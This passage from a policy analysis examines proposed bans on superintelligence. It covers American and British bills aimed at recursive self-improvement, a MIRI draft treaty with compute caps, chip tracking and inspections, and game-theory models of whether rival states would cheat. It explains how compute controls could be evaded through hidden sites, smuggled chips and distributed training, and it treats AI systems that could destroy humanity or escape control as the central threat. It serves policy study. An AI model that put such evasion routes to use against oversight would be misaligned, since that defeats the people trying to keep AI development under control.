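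Schlangen also complains that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they have done. This is a weaker objection, because many countries ban the private possession of nerve gas even if the owner never uses it. Such a ban is easier to justify when the ability is closely connected with the harm. A model that can hack could cause serious damage immediately, but speeding up AI research is not harmful in itself, so the case for banning a model that does so depends on the further claims that superintelligence would follow and that nobody could control it.

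### A narrower ban on self-improvement

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" on X the day after METR published its findings. In an interview on the podcast *Machine Gods*, released on 11 November, he called such a bill an important priority for the new Congress and said he thought some Republicans might support it. He would keep the ban until people had better control of the situation, unlike the permanent ban in his larger bill.

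A bill that dealt only with self-improvement would no longer make a model illegal for being able to hack. But when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill. Schlangen observes that the larger bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. If the new bill copied the larger bill's clause on AI research, it would keep one of the two clauses Schlangen objects to. It would need a better definition to avoid that objection.

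Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement, and the definition determines how much current work would have to stop. Congress could forbid companies to use AI to speed up their research greatly. That would probably stop what Anthropic is doing now, but it would also lead to continual disputes about how large the speed-up was. If Congress instead forbade only research with no human involvement, every company could continue as before, and could stay within the law later by keeping one employee in the process.

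Clause 6 of ControlAI's draft has a more practical test. Research counts as automated if an AI system influences the research's aims or methods and nobody has specified or approved them before each important stage. Most of the work METR described at Anthropic would probably not count as automated, because people still direct it. The law would start to restrict the company if its staff handed that role to AI. Inspectors could check records of who approved what, which would be much easier than estimating the rate of progress.

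However, clause 6 does not require the approval to be meaningful. The draft's rules on precursor skills disregard human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but that wording does not apply to research. A company might therefore stay within the law even if an employee approved 200 AI-written research plans in one morning without reading them. Parliament could extend the stricter wording to clause 6, but inspectors would then have to check whether the employee had understood the plans.

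Even with that correction, a ban on autonomous research would miss much of what worries Amodei. METR attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, and Anthropic mostly uses AI to assist human researchers, which would remain legal. A skinny bill could therefore be clear and leave today's systems alone only by allowing much of the current acceleration to continue. Stopping the acceleration would require restricting ordinary work at AI companies, which Reason objects to.

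### What chemical weapons law does differently

Treaties already ban things by purpose and control their ingredients. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in a type and quantity that fits that purpose. The treaty can therefore cover chlorine, which disinfects drinking water but has also been used to kill soldiers. The convention also lists particular chemicals and their precursors, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Companies may make thiodiglycol, but they must declare large quantities and admit inspectors.

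A purpose test would be easy to apply to a company that says it is building superintelligence, as OpenAI and Meta have. Companies could stop saying so, but courts often infer intentions from plans and conduct. The rule about quantities would be harder to copy. An ink factory with a thousand times more thiodiglycol than it needs would have to justify the excess, but a company that builds general-purpose AI can say that any additional ability will be useful to some customer. The test would work better for specialised tools, since the developer of a protein-design model would struggle to explain why it had trained the model to hack. The test could therefore protect much medical research from a badly drafted ban, but it would not show when a general assistant had become a step towards superintelligence.

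Chemists also know how to make mustard gas from thiodiglycol and how much it takes. Nobody knows how to build superintelligence, so the precursors in both bills are informed guesses. Automated AI research is a good guess, because the companies expect it to produce much stronger systems. Skill at acquiring money is a weaker one. The British draft would let ministers add new precursors, much as the convention's members added the Novichok nerve agents to their lists in 2019, but chemists already knew what those agents did.

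The convention controls many dual-use precursors through declarations and inspections, and reserves its strictest rules for weapons and for chemicals with almost no peaceful use. ControlAI's register of compute follows the same pattern. The American ban on possessing a system with any precursor characteristic is closer to the convention's rules for finished weapons, even though the banned system might be used mostly for routine work such as correcting spreadsheets.

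Lawmakers can sometimes draw a clear line without settling the question behind it. In 1990 the British Parliament prohibited scientists from keeping a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. People disagree about when an embryo acquires the moral status of a person, but laboratories can easily measure 14 days. The American bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations could work in a similar way if developers can measure it and it comes early enough, even if it doesn't mark the point at which superintelligence begins. Embryos develop at the same speed every year, but the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, so Congress would have to keep lowering the threshold.

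## How a treaty would limit development and check compliance

A government could enforce a domestic limit on training compute by sending officials into its own data centers. Under a treaty, it would also have to know what its rivals were doing in theirs. Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the most detailed plan for this, a draft agreement of 15 articles, in November 2025. When it appeared again in July 2026, in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, they repeated that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. They call the draft's numbers their best guesses and leave many details to annexes that negotiators would write.

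### An agreement run by Washington and Beijing

At first, the United States and China would be the only members of an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would keep a register of AI chips, rule on training runs and propose changes to the limits. Its director-general could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the United States and China would decide. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could take part without signing, much as it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

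Members would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Officials would rarely need to apply that definition, because any AI development that broke the training limits without permission would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. This would avoid most of the arguments over definitions that the American and British bills are likely to cause. However, a company that broke the limits to build a better translation tool would be in the same legal position as one that broke them to build superintelligence.

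The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the American bill. Developers could do runs of up to 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. For runs in between, a company would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, use only approved methods, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The inspectors could not take data away, but the Technical Body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the model looked dangerous. The Technical Body could also allow exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for work such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

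By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the upper limit. The treaty would let people keep using them but would ban training any of them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

### Finding the chips and checking their use

The draft measures computing power against Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies use. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them to a monitored data center and use them remotely.

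The number 16 is based on how long a prohibited training run would take. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 using 16-bit numbers, and training uses 40% of that capacity. Sixteen chips would then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and take about five years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50% utilization and 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed. Under either set of assumptions, an unregistered cluster of this size could reach 10²² FLOP within weeks but would need years to reach the prohibited level.

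Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. Under a slower timetable in an appendix to the draft, they would be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest by the second year. On this timetable, governments would probably miss the 120-day deadline for the smallest clusters, although most of the world's AI chips are in large ones.

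New chips would be easier to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could track chips from these few factories to their buyers. Members could trade chips but would normally refuse to sell them to anyone outside the agreement.

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, would remain legal, so inspectors would need to distinguish it from training. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so slow cables between chips would make large training runs impractical. Inspectors could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and repeat some of a company's declared computations to check that the results matched. If they still could not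 be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Military data centers could have fewer visits from foreigners and more automated checks, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other treaty members might consider this unfair.

### Limits on research

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because better methods could undermine the compute limits. It also restricts research on better AI chips, new ways of making them, and ways to train AI outside monitored sites. For the most dangerous topics, members would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing the research. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal unless it made AI more capable in general.

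Officials would often struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart. In 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a paper about machine translation. An official might reasonably have approved the research as work on a particular use. According to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, the transformer cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

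American and Chinese officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred essential to the most advanced work. Two governments could track that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have a basic technical knowledge of AI, so a capable outsider could easily escape notice.

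An American ban might also conflict with the right to free speech. Since 1946, federal law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its case against a magazine in 1979.

### Inspections and the use of force

A member that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, but no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Both council members would have to approve each inspection, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

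Scher and colleagues expect each power to rely on its own satellites and spies as well. They also propose protecting whistleblowers and offering them asylum. These sources might reveal a hidden site, and vetoing an inspection would itself be suspicious, but the other government might never get the proof an inspection could provide.

If a country inside or outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data center. Other members would agree not to treat an attack that met the draft's conditions as aggression. A single government could order an attack if it considered the evidence credible, and the council would review the decision only afterwards. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to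 surrender or disable its large chip clusters. It could still face an attack if it later tried to build superintelligence.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft, contained much less on enforcement. It proposed the same upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, with safety rules starting at 10²¹. Governments would report their own hardware and promise to negotiate over an agency to check those reports. An annual conference in Geneva would review the limit as algorithms improved, but the treaty would not restrict research into better algorithms. Miotti's draft was stricter in one respect, because it would prohibit people from possessing or using any system above the limit. The MIRI agreement would allow existing models, which would cause much less disruption but leave the most capable systems of the day in use.

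### How quickly the limits would wear out

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly drop in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of 27 in three years, so a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. If the yearly drop is sixfold, it would take about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP. Both figures are below the draft's upper limit.

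Nobody knows the true rate precisely. Barnett (2026), one of the draft's four authors, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year in *The Closing Window*. His MIRI colleague Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes that the treaty would slow improvements in algorithms to 50% a year. The table shows how long 16 chips, running at the speed in the earlier example, would need to train a model that first took 10²⁵ FLOP, after three years of improvement at each rate.

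| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years | Training time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 15 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.8 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP | 12 weeks |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2 hours |

The highest estimate is hard to believe as a steady rate. If it had held since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, anyone with 16 chips could now reproduce that model in an afternoon, and there is no sign that anyone can. Even at the lowest estimate, a cluster small enough to escape registration could train the model in less than two years. At Rahman's slower rate, it would take 15 years. The chip limit therefore depends heavily on the research limits, which are much harder to check.

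The Technical Body could lower the training limit as algorithms improved, but it would also have to lower the limit on unregistered chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that a limit of 8 H100s might eventually be necessary. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, halving the chip limit would offset less than eight months of progress.

### Which checks already exist

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) identifies more than 20 ways to check compliance and arranges them in six layers. Each layer includes a method for every part of the task, so checks could continue if one layer failed. Some methods are much closer to ready than others, and the paper also lists unsolved research problems.

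| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Sites with about 10,000 H100s or more | Available now |
| Sales records | Who bought which chips | Available now, with gaps where chips were smuggled |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | What is inside a known building | Routine in nuclear inspections |
| Location tracking through software updates | Where an existing chip is | Possible, but owners could refuse the update and a state could probably defeat it |
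| Timing signals between a chip and a trusted server | How far away the chip could be | Proposed for new chips |
| Tamper-resistant controls inside chips | What kind of work a chip is doing | Prototypes and demonstrations |
| Proof that every copy of a model has been deleted | That nobody can use the model again | Unsolved |

Controls inside chips would make the treaty much less intrusive, because inspectors could check on chips without staying in the building. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and others that it would take two to five years to develop controls able to withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that estimate. Fitting the controls to existing chips might then take one or two years, and waiting for new chips to replace the old ones might take four. The whole process might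 therefore take three to seven years with refitted chips, or six to nine with new ones.

Less secure versions could be ready within months, but Barnett thinks the controls must withstand attacks by governments, and the early work falls short of that. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that governments might not have time to test and install new mechanisms if they started only after an AI disaster. Some of the work has to happen in sequence, so more money would not always speed it up.

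Governments could start a treaty sooner with the methods they already have, but they would have to keep foreign inspectors in data centers or switch chips off. Governments and companies would find either of these harder to accept.

### Hidden sites and smuggled chips

Large data centers would be hard to hide, but smaller ones are a greater problem. The times in the table are based on Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed. Rahman cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, so 10²⁶ FLOP is about 1.5 times that estimate.

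| H100s at one site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Very good |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably good |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Possibly poor |

A site with 1,000 chips might escape notice and could exceed the treaty's limit in under two weeks. The resulting model would probably not be very dangerous with today's algorithms, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expected danger. The operators would have to keep the site secret for about three years to train a model on the scale of a leading one. The treaty is therefore much better at preventing a large secret project than at catching every violation. This protection would weaken as algorithms improved, because the same hidden site could train a more capable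 model each year.

Smuggled chips make it harder to know how many sites to look for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Sales records would not show where those chips went. Barnett adds that governments expecting a treaty might stockpile chips, or refuse to let anyone count the ones in military facilities. A state that put 100,000 smuggled chips in one place would need about 70 megawatts for the chips alone. Satellites and electricity records might reveal this, so the state would be safer spreading the chips out.

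### Training spread across many small sites

Rahman studied whether a developer could train a large model on clusters that are each too small to require registration. Chips in a data center normally exchange data constantly during training. In a newer family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends the others a compressed summary of what changed. An internet connection of 100 megabits a second is enough for this, while data centers commonly use connections thousands of times faster.

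Rahman built a simulator from published experiments and assumed that the developer could train for about two years. In the simulation, two sites with 16 H100s each could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, using about $1.6 million of hardware. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 34 sites and $31 million, and one of 10²⁶ would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. The 10²⁶ run would be very inefficient because each site would have too little memory for a large model, so the developer would have to train a small one for too long. The resulting model would be about as good as one trained efficiently with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

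These projections go well beyond what anyone has demonstrated. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the experiments behind the simulator's main estimates used at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman is confident that developers could cross the lower thresholds but much less certain about the figures above 10²⁶. A two-site run is close enough to published work that the treaty's drafters should take it seriously.

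Spreading out the chips would not make such a run legal, because the draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, even if they are in different cities. Rahman's two sites would therefore have to register, but they would be hard to find. Training would use less than 40 megabits a second, well under the average American home's download speed, and the developer could encrypt and disguise the traffic. Rahman therefore has little hope for internet monitoring and prefers registers of chips, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

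Rahman would also register clusters by memory, not just speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are slightly slower than 16 H100s, so they fall below the draft's limit, but they have about three times as much memory. A memory limit would force each site to train a smaller model or split one across several sites, and either would make training less efficient.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a more fundamental objection from Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance. Mueller argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over the world's computers. If distributed training keeps improving, large runs could become undetectable within a decade. Rahman's figures support this objection for runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a small company could afford. They support it less at 10²⁶ FLOP, because thousands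 of secret sites would need staff, deliveries and repairs throughout the run, any of which could expose the project.

### Improving models that already exist

A developer could also start with an existing model and train it further. The draft limits this further training to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models, but this lower limit would be easier to break in secret. At the speed in the first example, 16 unregistered chips would reach it in about six months. Developers have already published many powerful models for anyone to download, and inspectors could not know who was modifying a copy.

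Some improvements require no training. A model can often solve harder problems if its operator lets it work for longer, and users sometimes find better ways of writing instructions. The draft would restrict research into more capable methods of inference, but it could not prevent somebody from finding a better instruction by chance. The Technical Body would test existing models to see whether such discoveries had made them more dangerous. It could then tighten the rules on training and research, but everyone with a copy of the model would still have the improved ability.

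Governments could not reliably recall a dangerous model either. Barnett notes that the files for a leading open model take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and that companies routinely save many copies during training. A company might delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival government.

### What the drafters leave uncovered

Scher and colleagues write that their methods for detecting secret violations "do not prevent overt violations". If a government openly broke the agreement, the others would have to rely on sanctions or force. Scher and colleagues say that countries outside the agreement and secret projects by members might defeat it, and that it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work. Their proposal would also allow people to keep small numbers of unregistered chips, so someone could gradually collect enough for an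 illegal cluster.

Their scheme offers little protection against a new kind of AI that needs far less compute. A few researchers might develop one on ordinary computers, and satellites and chip registers would not reveal their work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement "would not be robust to their success". Interviews and whistleblowers might expose such a group, but a small team that believed in its work could keep a secret much more easily than a data center's staff.

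The drafters considered their plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, in late 2025. They assumed people could safely keep using existing models, because it was not obvious that those models could speed up the development of superintelligence much. That assumption is now harder to defend, since METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help build a dangerous successor. If current models meet that description, governments would have to monitor how people use existing models, as well as checking for new training runs. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few chips can run it, and the draft leaves clusters that small unmonitored. Barnett thinks containing such models might be prohibitively difficult.

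## Whether rival states would keep to a ban

Many critics expect a ban to fail because inspectors can detect cheating but cannot make a state want to comply. In their view, a careful country would stop work while a reckless one continued in secret and became the only country with superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a path to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

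*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, quotes two stronger versions of the objection. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any treaty would be unstable because a state that fell months behind might stay behind forever, so each side would fear that the other was about to break the treaty. The commentator Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence is not a reassuring precedent. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them and retaliate if attacked, but he says that building superintelligence is the same act as firing it, so a country that kept to the ban would have nothing to retaliate with.

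### A model with two states

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows when a state would gain by cheating. Each of two states can build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. Winning the race is worth 10 and losing it −10. If either builds, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that subtracts 100 from each state's total. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

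A state that breaks the ban while its rival complies can expect 10(1 − p) − 100p, so it gains on average from cheating only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. The table shows one state's average result at four levels of risk.

| What the states do | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, its rival holds back | 8.9 | 4.5 | −1 | −12 |
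| Both build | −1 | −5 | −10 | −20 |
| It holds back, its rival builds | −10.9 | −14.5 | −19 | −28 |

At a risk of 5%, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building, whatever its rival does. It gets 4.5 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −5 instead of −14.5 if the rival builds. Both therefore build and get −5, although each would get 0 if both held back.

At 10%, a state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat, because cheating would leave it with −1 instead of 0. But if it believes the rival is building, it will build too, since −10 is better than −19. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They argue that checks on a treaty could be far from perfect and still work, because neither side would want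 to cheat on a partner it trusted.

In this model, the higher the risk, the less sure a state has to be that its rival is complying. At a 20% risk, it should hold back if it is more than 40% sure. At 10%, it has to be more than 90% sure. It would also need more confidence if it feared defeat more. If losing were worth −50, the 40% threshold would rise to 67%.

Racing by both states is stable here partly because a second racer adds no danger. In reality, competition might lead both states to neglect safety. If joining a race raised the risk from 10% to more than 19%, a state would do better to hold back even while its rival was building.

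The 9% threshold assumes that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. Under the general rule in the LessWrong post, the threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash believes the risk would have to be well above 50% before states held back, but that would be right only for a government that valued winning at least as much as it feared catastrophe. Some leaders might value winning that much, since, as a reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* pointed out, superintelligence could mean the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely for an individual ruler.

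A government that takes the danger seriously may still build superintelligence if it expects its rival to. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, so building looks safer. A treaty could change that decision by reducing the 20% to less than 10%, even if no one became more afraid of AI.

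### Where more detailed models differ

Roussel and colleagues allow one state to be ahead of the other, and assume that a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the winner takes everything and superintelligence is very likely to be possible, their formulas make a mutual pause between two equally advanced states stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If one state is instead far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning, the threshold for the state behind rises to about 3.6. If a catastrophe were three times as bad as winning is good, the leader would pause, but the state behind would race for the chance to overtake it.

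This result gives more hope for a temporary ban than a permanent one. In the model, states that pause still build superintelligence eventually, with no risk, and one of them wins. A permanent ban would take away that prize. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the October 2025 petition.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a choice between fast and careful development in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. In the model, one of the two countries is certain to succeed, so it fits a slowdown better than a ban. If cheating raised a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 70%, and finishing first was worth 10 more than finishing second, the cheat would gain only 2 on average. Under a ban, a successful cheat would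 gain the whole prize. Promises to slow down may therefore be easier to keep than promises to stop, though breaking them would also add less danger.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that make the choice repeatedly. Cooperation is easier if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and the decisive breakthrough seems unlikely in any one year. It becomes harder as the breakthrough approaches, because a country has less future cooperation to lose. Countries therefore have a reason to negotiate early. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, finds that dangers that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

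### The dispute over China

In all these models, a government acts on its own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. Hinton's estimate of 10–20% is above the 9% threshold, so an American official who accepted it would want to keep a ban that China also kept. An official who accepted Dean Ball's 0.01% would see an easy gain from cheating, and would probably expect Chinese officials to see it too. Two Americans who argue about whether China would cheat may therefore disagree less about China's honesty than about how dangerous its leaders think superintelligence is.

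For a ban to hold, both governments have to be worried. If Washington put the risk at 15% and Beijing put it at 3%, China would expect to gain 6.7 by cheating on a compliant United States. Washington, knowing this, would have to race as well. Evidence that convinced Beijing of the danger might help, but making Americans more afraid would not. Abraham and colleagues likewise conclude that cooperation needs a shared assessment of the danger and a way for the two governments to exchange information. Each would find the other's warnings hard to trust, because each would benefit from frightening its rival into stopping.

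Talk of a race can also help start one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence yet, but think it might feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. That worry makes sense in a trust dilemma, where a state that expects its rival to build will build too. Still, Chinese restraint today would not prove that China would keep a treaty after a breakthrough.

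### What detection and penalties change

So far, nobody in the model detects cheating. Suppose that the other side has some chance of discovering a secret project before it succeeds. The table shows the risk of catastrophe below which a state still does better by cheating.

| What happens after discovery | 25% chance of discovery | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others stop the project but impose no penalty | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
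| Others stop it and impose a penalty worth 5 | 7.6% | 4.5% | Cheating never pays |
| The rival starts building too | 7.0% | 4.8% | 2.4% |

Stopping the project without a penalty does not change the threshold for cheating. A state that is caught loses its chance of winning but also escapes the risk of catastrophe, so it has no reason not to try. A penalty worth half as much as victory makes a large difference, especially when discovery is likely. Sanctions would need to last, and the countries that imposed them would lose trade.

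The last row needs no sanctions. The threat to resume building is believable because a state that catches a rival cheating does better by racing than by holding back. However, the threat deters cheating only if the state would discover it early enough to catch up, and carrying out the threat would start the race the treaty was supposed to prevent.

### What earlier treaties show

Scher cites older treaties to show that governments have done similar things before, but warns that these precedents do not make an AI treaty normal or easy. The treaties have had mixed results, and the reasons for their successes varied.

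The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep nuclear weapons. The other members renounced them and got access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it now. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, cheated and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Most governments have therefore gone without a decisive weapon for decades even though a few others built one, though many had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. The treaty also set no date for the strongest countries to disarm, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to bind the United States and China from the start.

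Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. Both countries had kept many other nuclear weapons, so neither depended on the other's honesty for its survival. A country that discovered a rival's secret superintelligence too late might have no comparable protection.

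Critics of a ban have their best precedent in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it, joined it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped to run the programme, later said he had believed that the Americans had a secret one too, although the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969. A treaty with weak checks thus failed to stop a major power from cheating or to reassure that power's scientists that their rival was complying.

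The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and Hunt points out that 98% of the world's nations have ratified it. By 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. Yet Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection. The convention has been much better at eliminating large arsenals than at preventing small violations. That is still a considerable success, because a few hidden tonnes of chemical weapons cannot overturn the balance of power. The same record would be less reassuring for a ban on superintelligence, because one hidden system might overturn that balance.

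The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), profitable ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Detection and outside pressure worked, but chemical companies also had substitutes to sell. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence hope that controllable AI tools could be a similar substitute, though nobody knows whether they would be nearly as profitable.

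### How AI differs

Scher puts the market for CFCs at about $10 billion when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and contrasts this with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in August 2025. Comparing a market's size with a company's value exaggerates the gap, but AI investors still have far more to lose. People also already saw nerve gas as a weapon, whereas many see a more capable AI model as just a better product.

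Governments run nuclear weapons programmes, but private companies do most AI work, so a government might sincerely want to keep a ban and still fail to stop one of its own companies from breaking it. A rival might not believe that the government didn't intend the violation. Political change adds to the uncertainty. An American president can reverse a predecessor's policy, and Roussel and colleagues note that elections can favour decisions that harm a country in the long run.

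Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. Inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets, so states often prefer an arms race. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem with superintelligence, because a project to build it would look different from ordinary AI work and no economy would depend on it yet. That now seems too optimistic, because companies train their most capable general models for commercial use, and an inspector looking for a superintelligence project would have to examine the same computers.

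A model's files are also much easier to copy than a missile, so spies might steal the winning state's system and soon end the winner's advantage. This could weaken the temptation to cheat. If that risk halved the value of winning in the example, the threshold would fall from about 9% to 4.8%. But theft would also let other states, perhaps less careful ones, run a dangerous system they could not have built themselves.

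### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and hidden damage to training runs, and could bomb data centers as a last resort. Expecting this response should deter states from trying.

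A government that feared a rival's victory would have its own reason to act, even without trust between states or an agreed treaty text. But it would still need to know what was happening inside the rival's laboratories and to judge how close the rival's project was to success.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop a project, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless. They cite other critics of mutual sabotage, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, 2025). Rendall and colleagues accept that a government might risk nuclear war if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

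Suppose, in the two-state model, that carrying out the threat to attack would certainly stop the rival's project but might start a nuclear war as bad as an AI catastrophe. Attacking would then be better than joining the race only if nuclear war was less likely than an AI catastrophe. A government that put the AI risk at 5% should not accept a 10% chance of nuclear war to prevent it. Quiet sabotage would be less dangerous, but a company with backup copies of its model could soon resume work.

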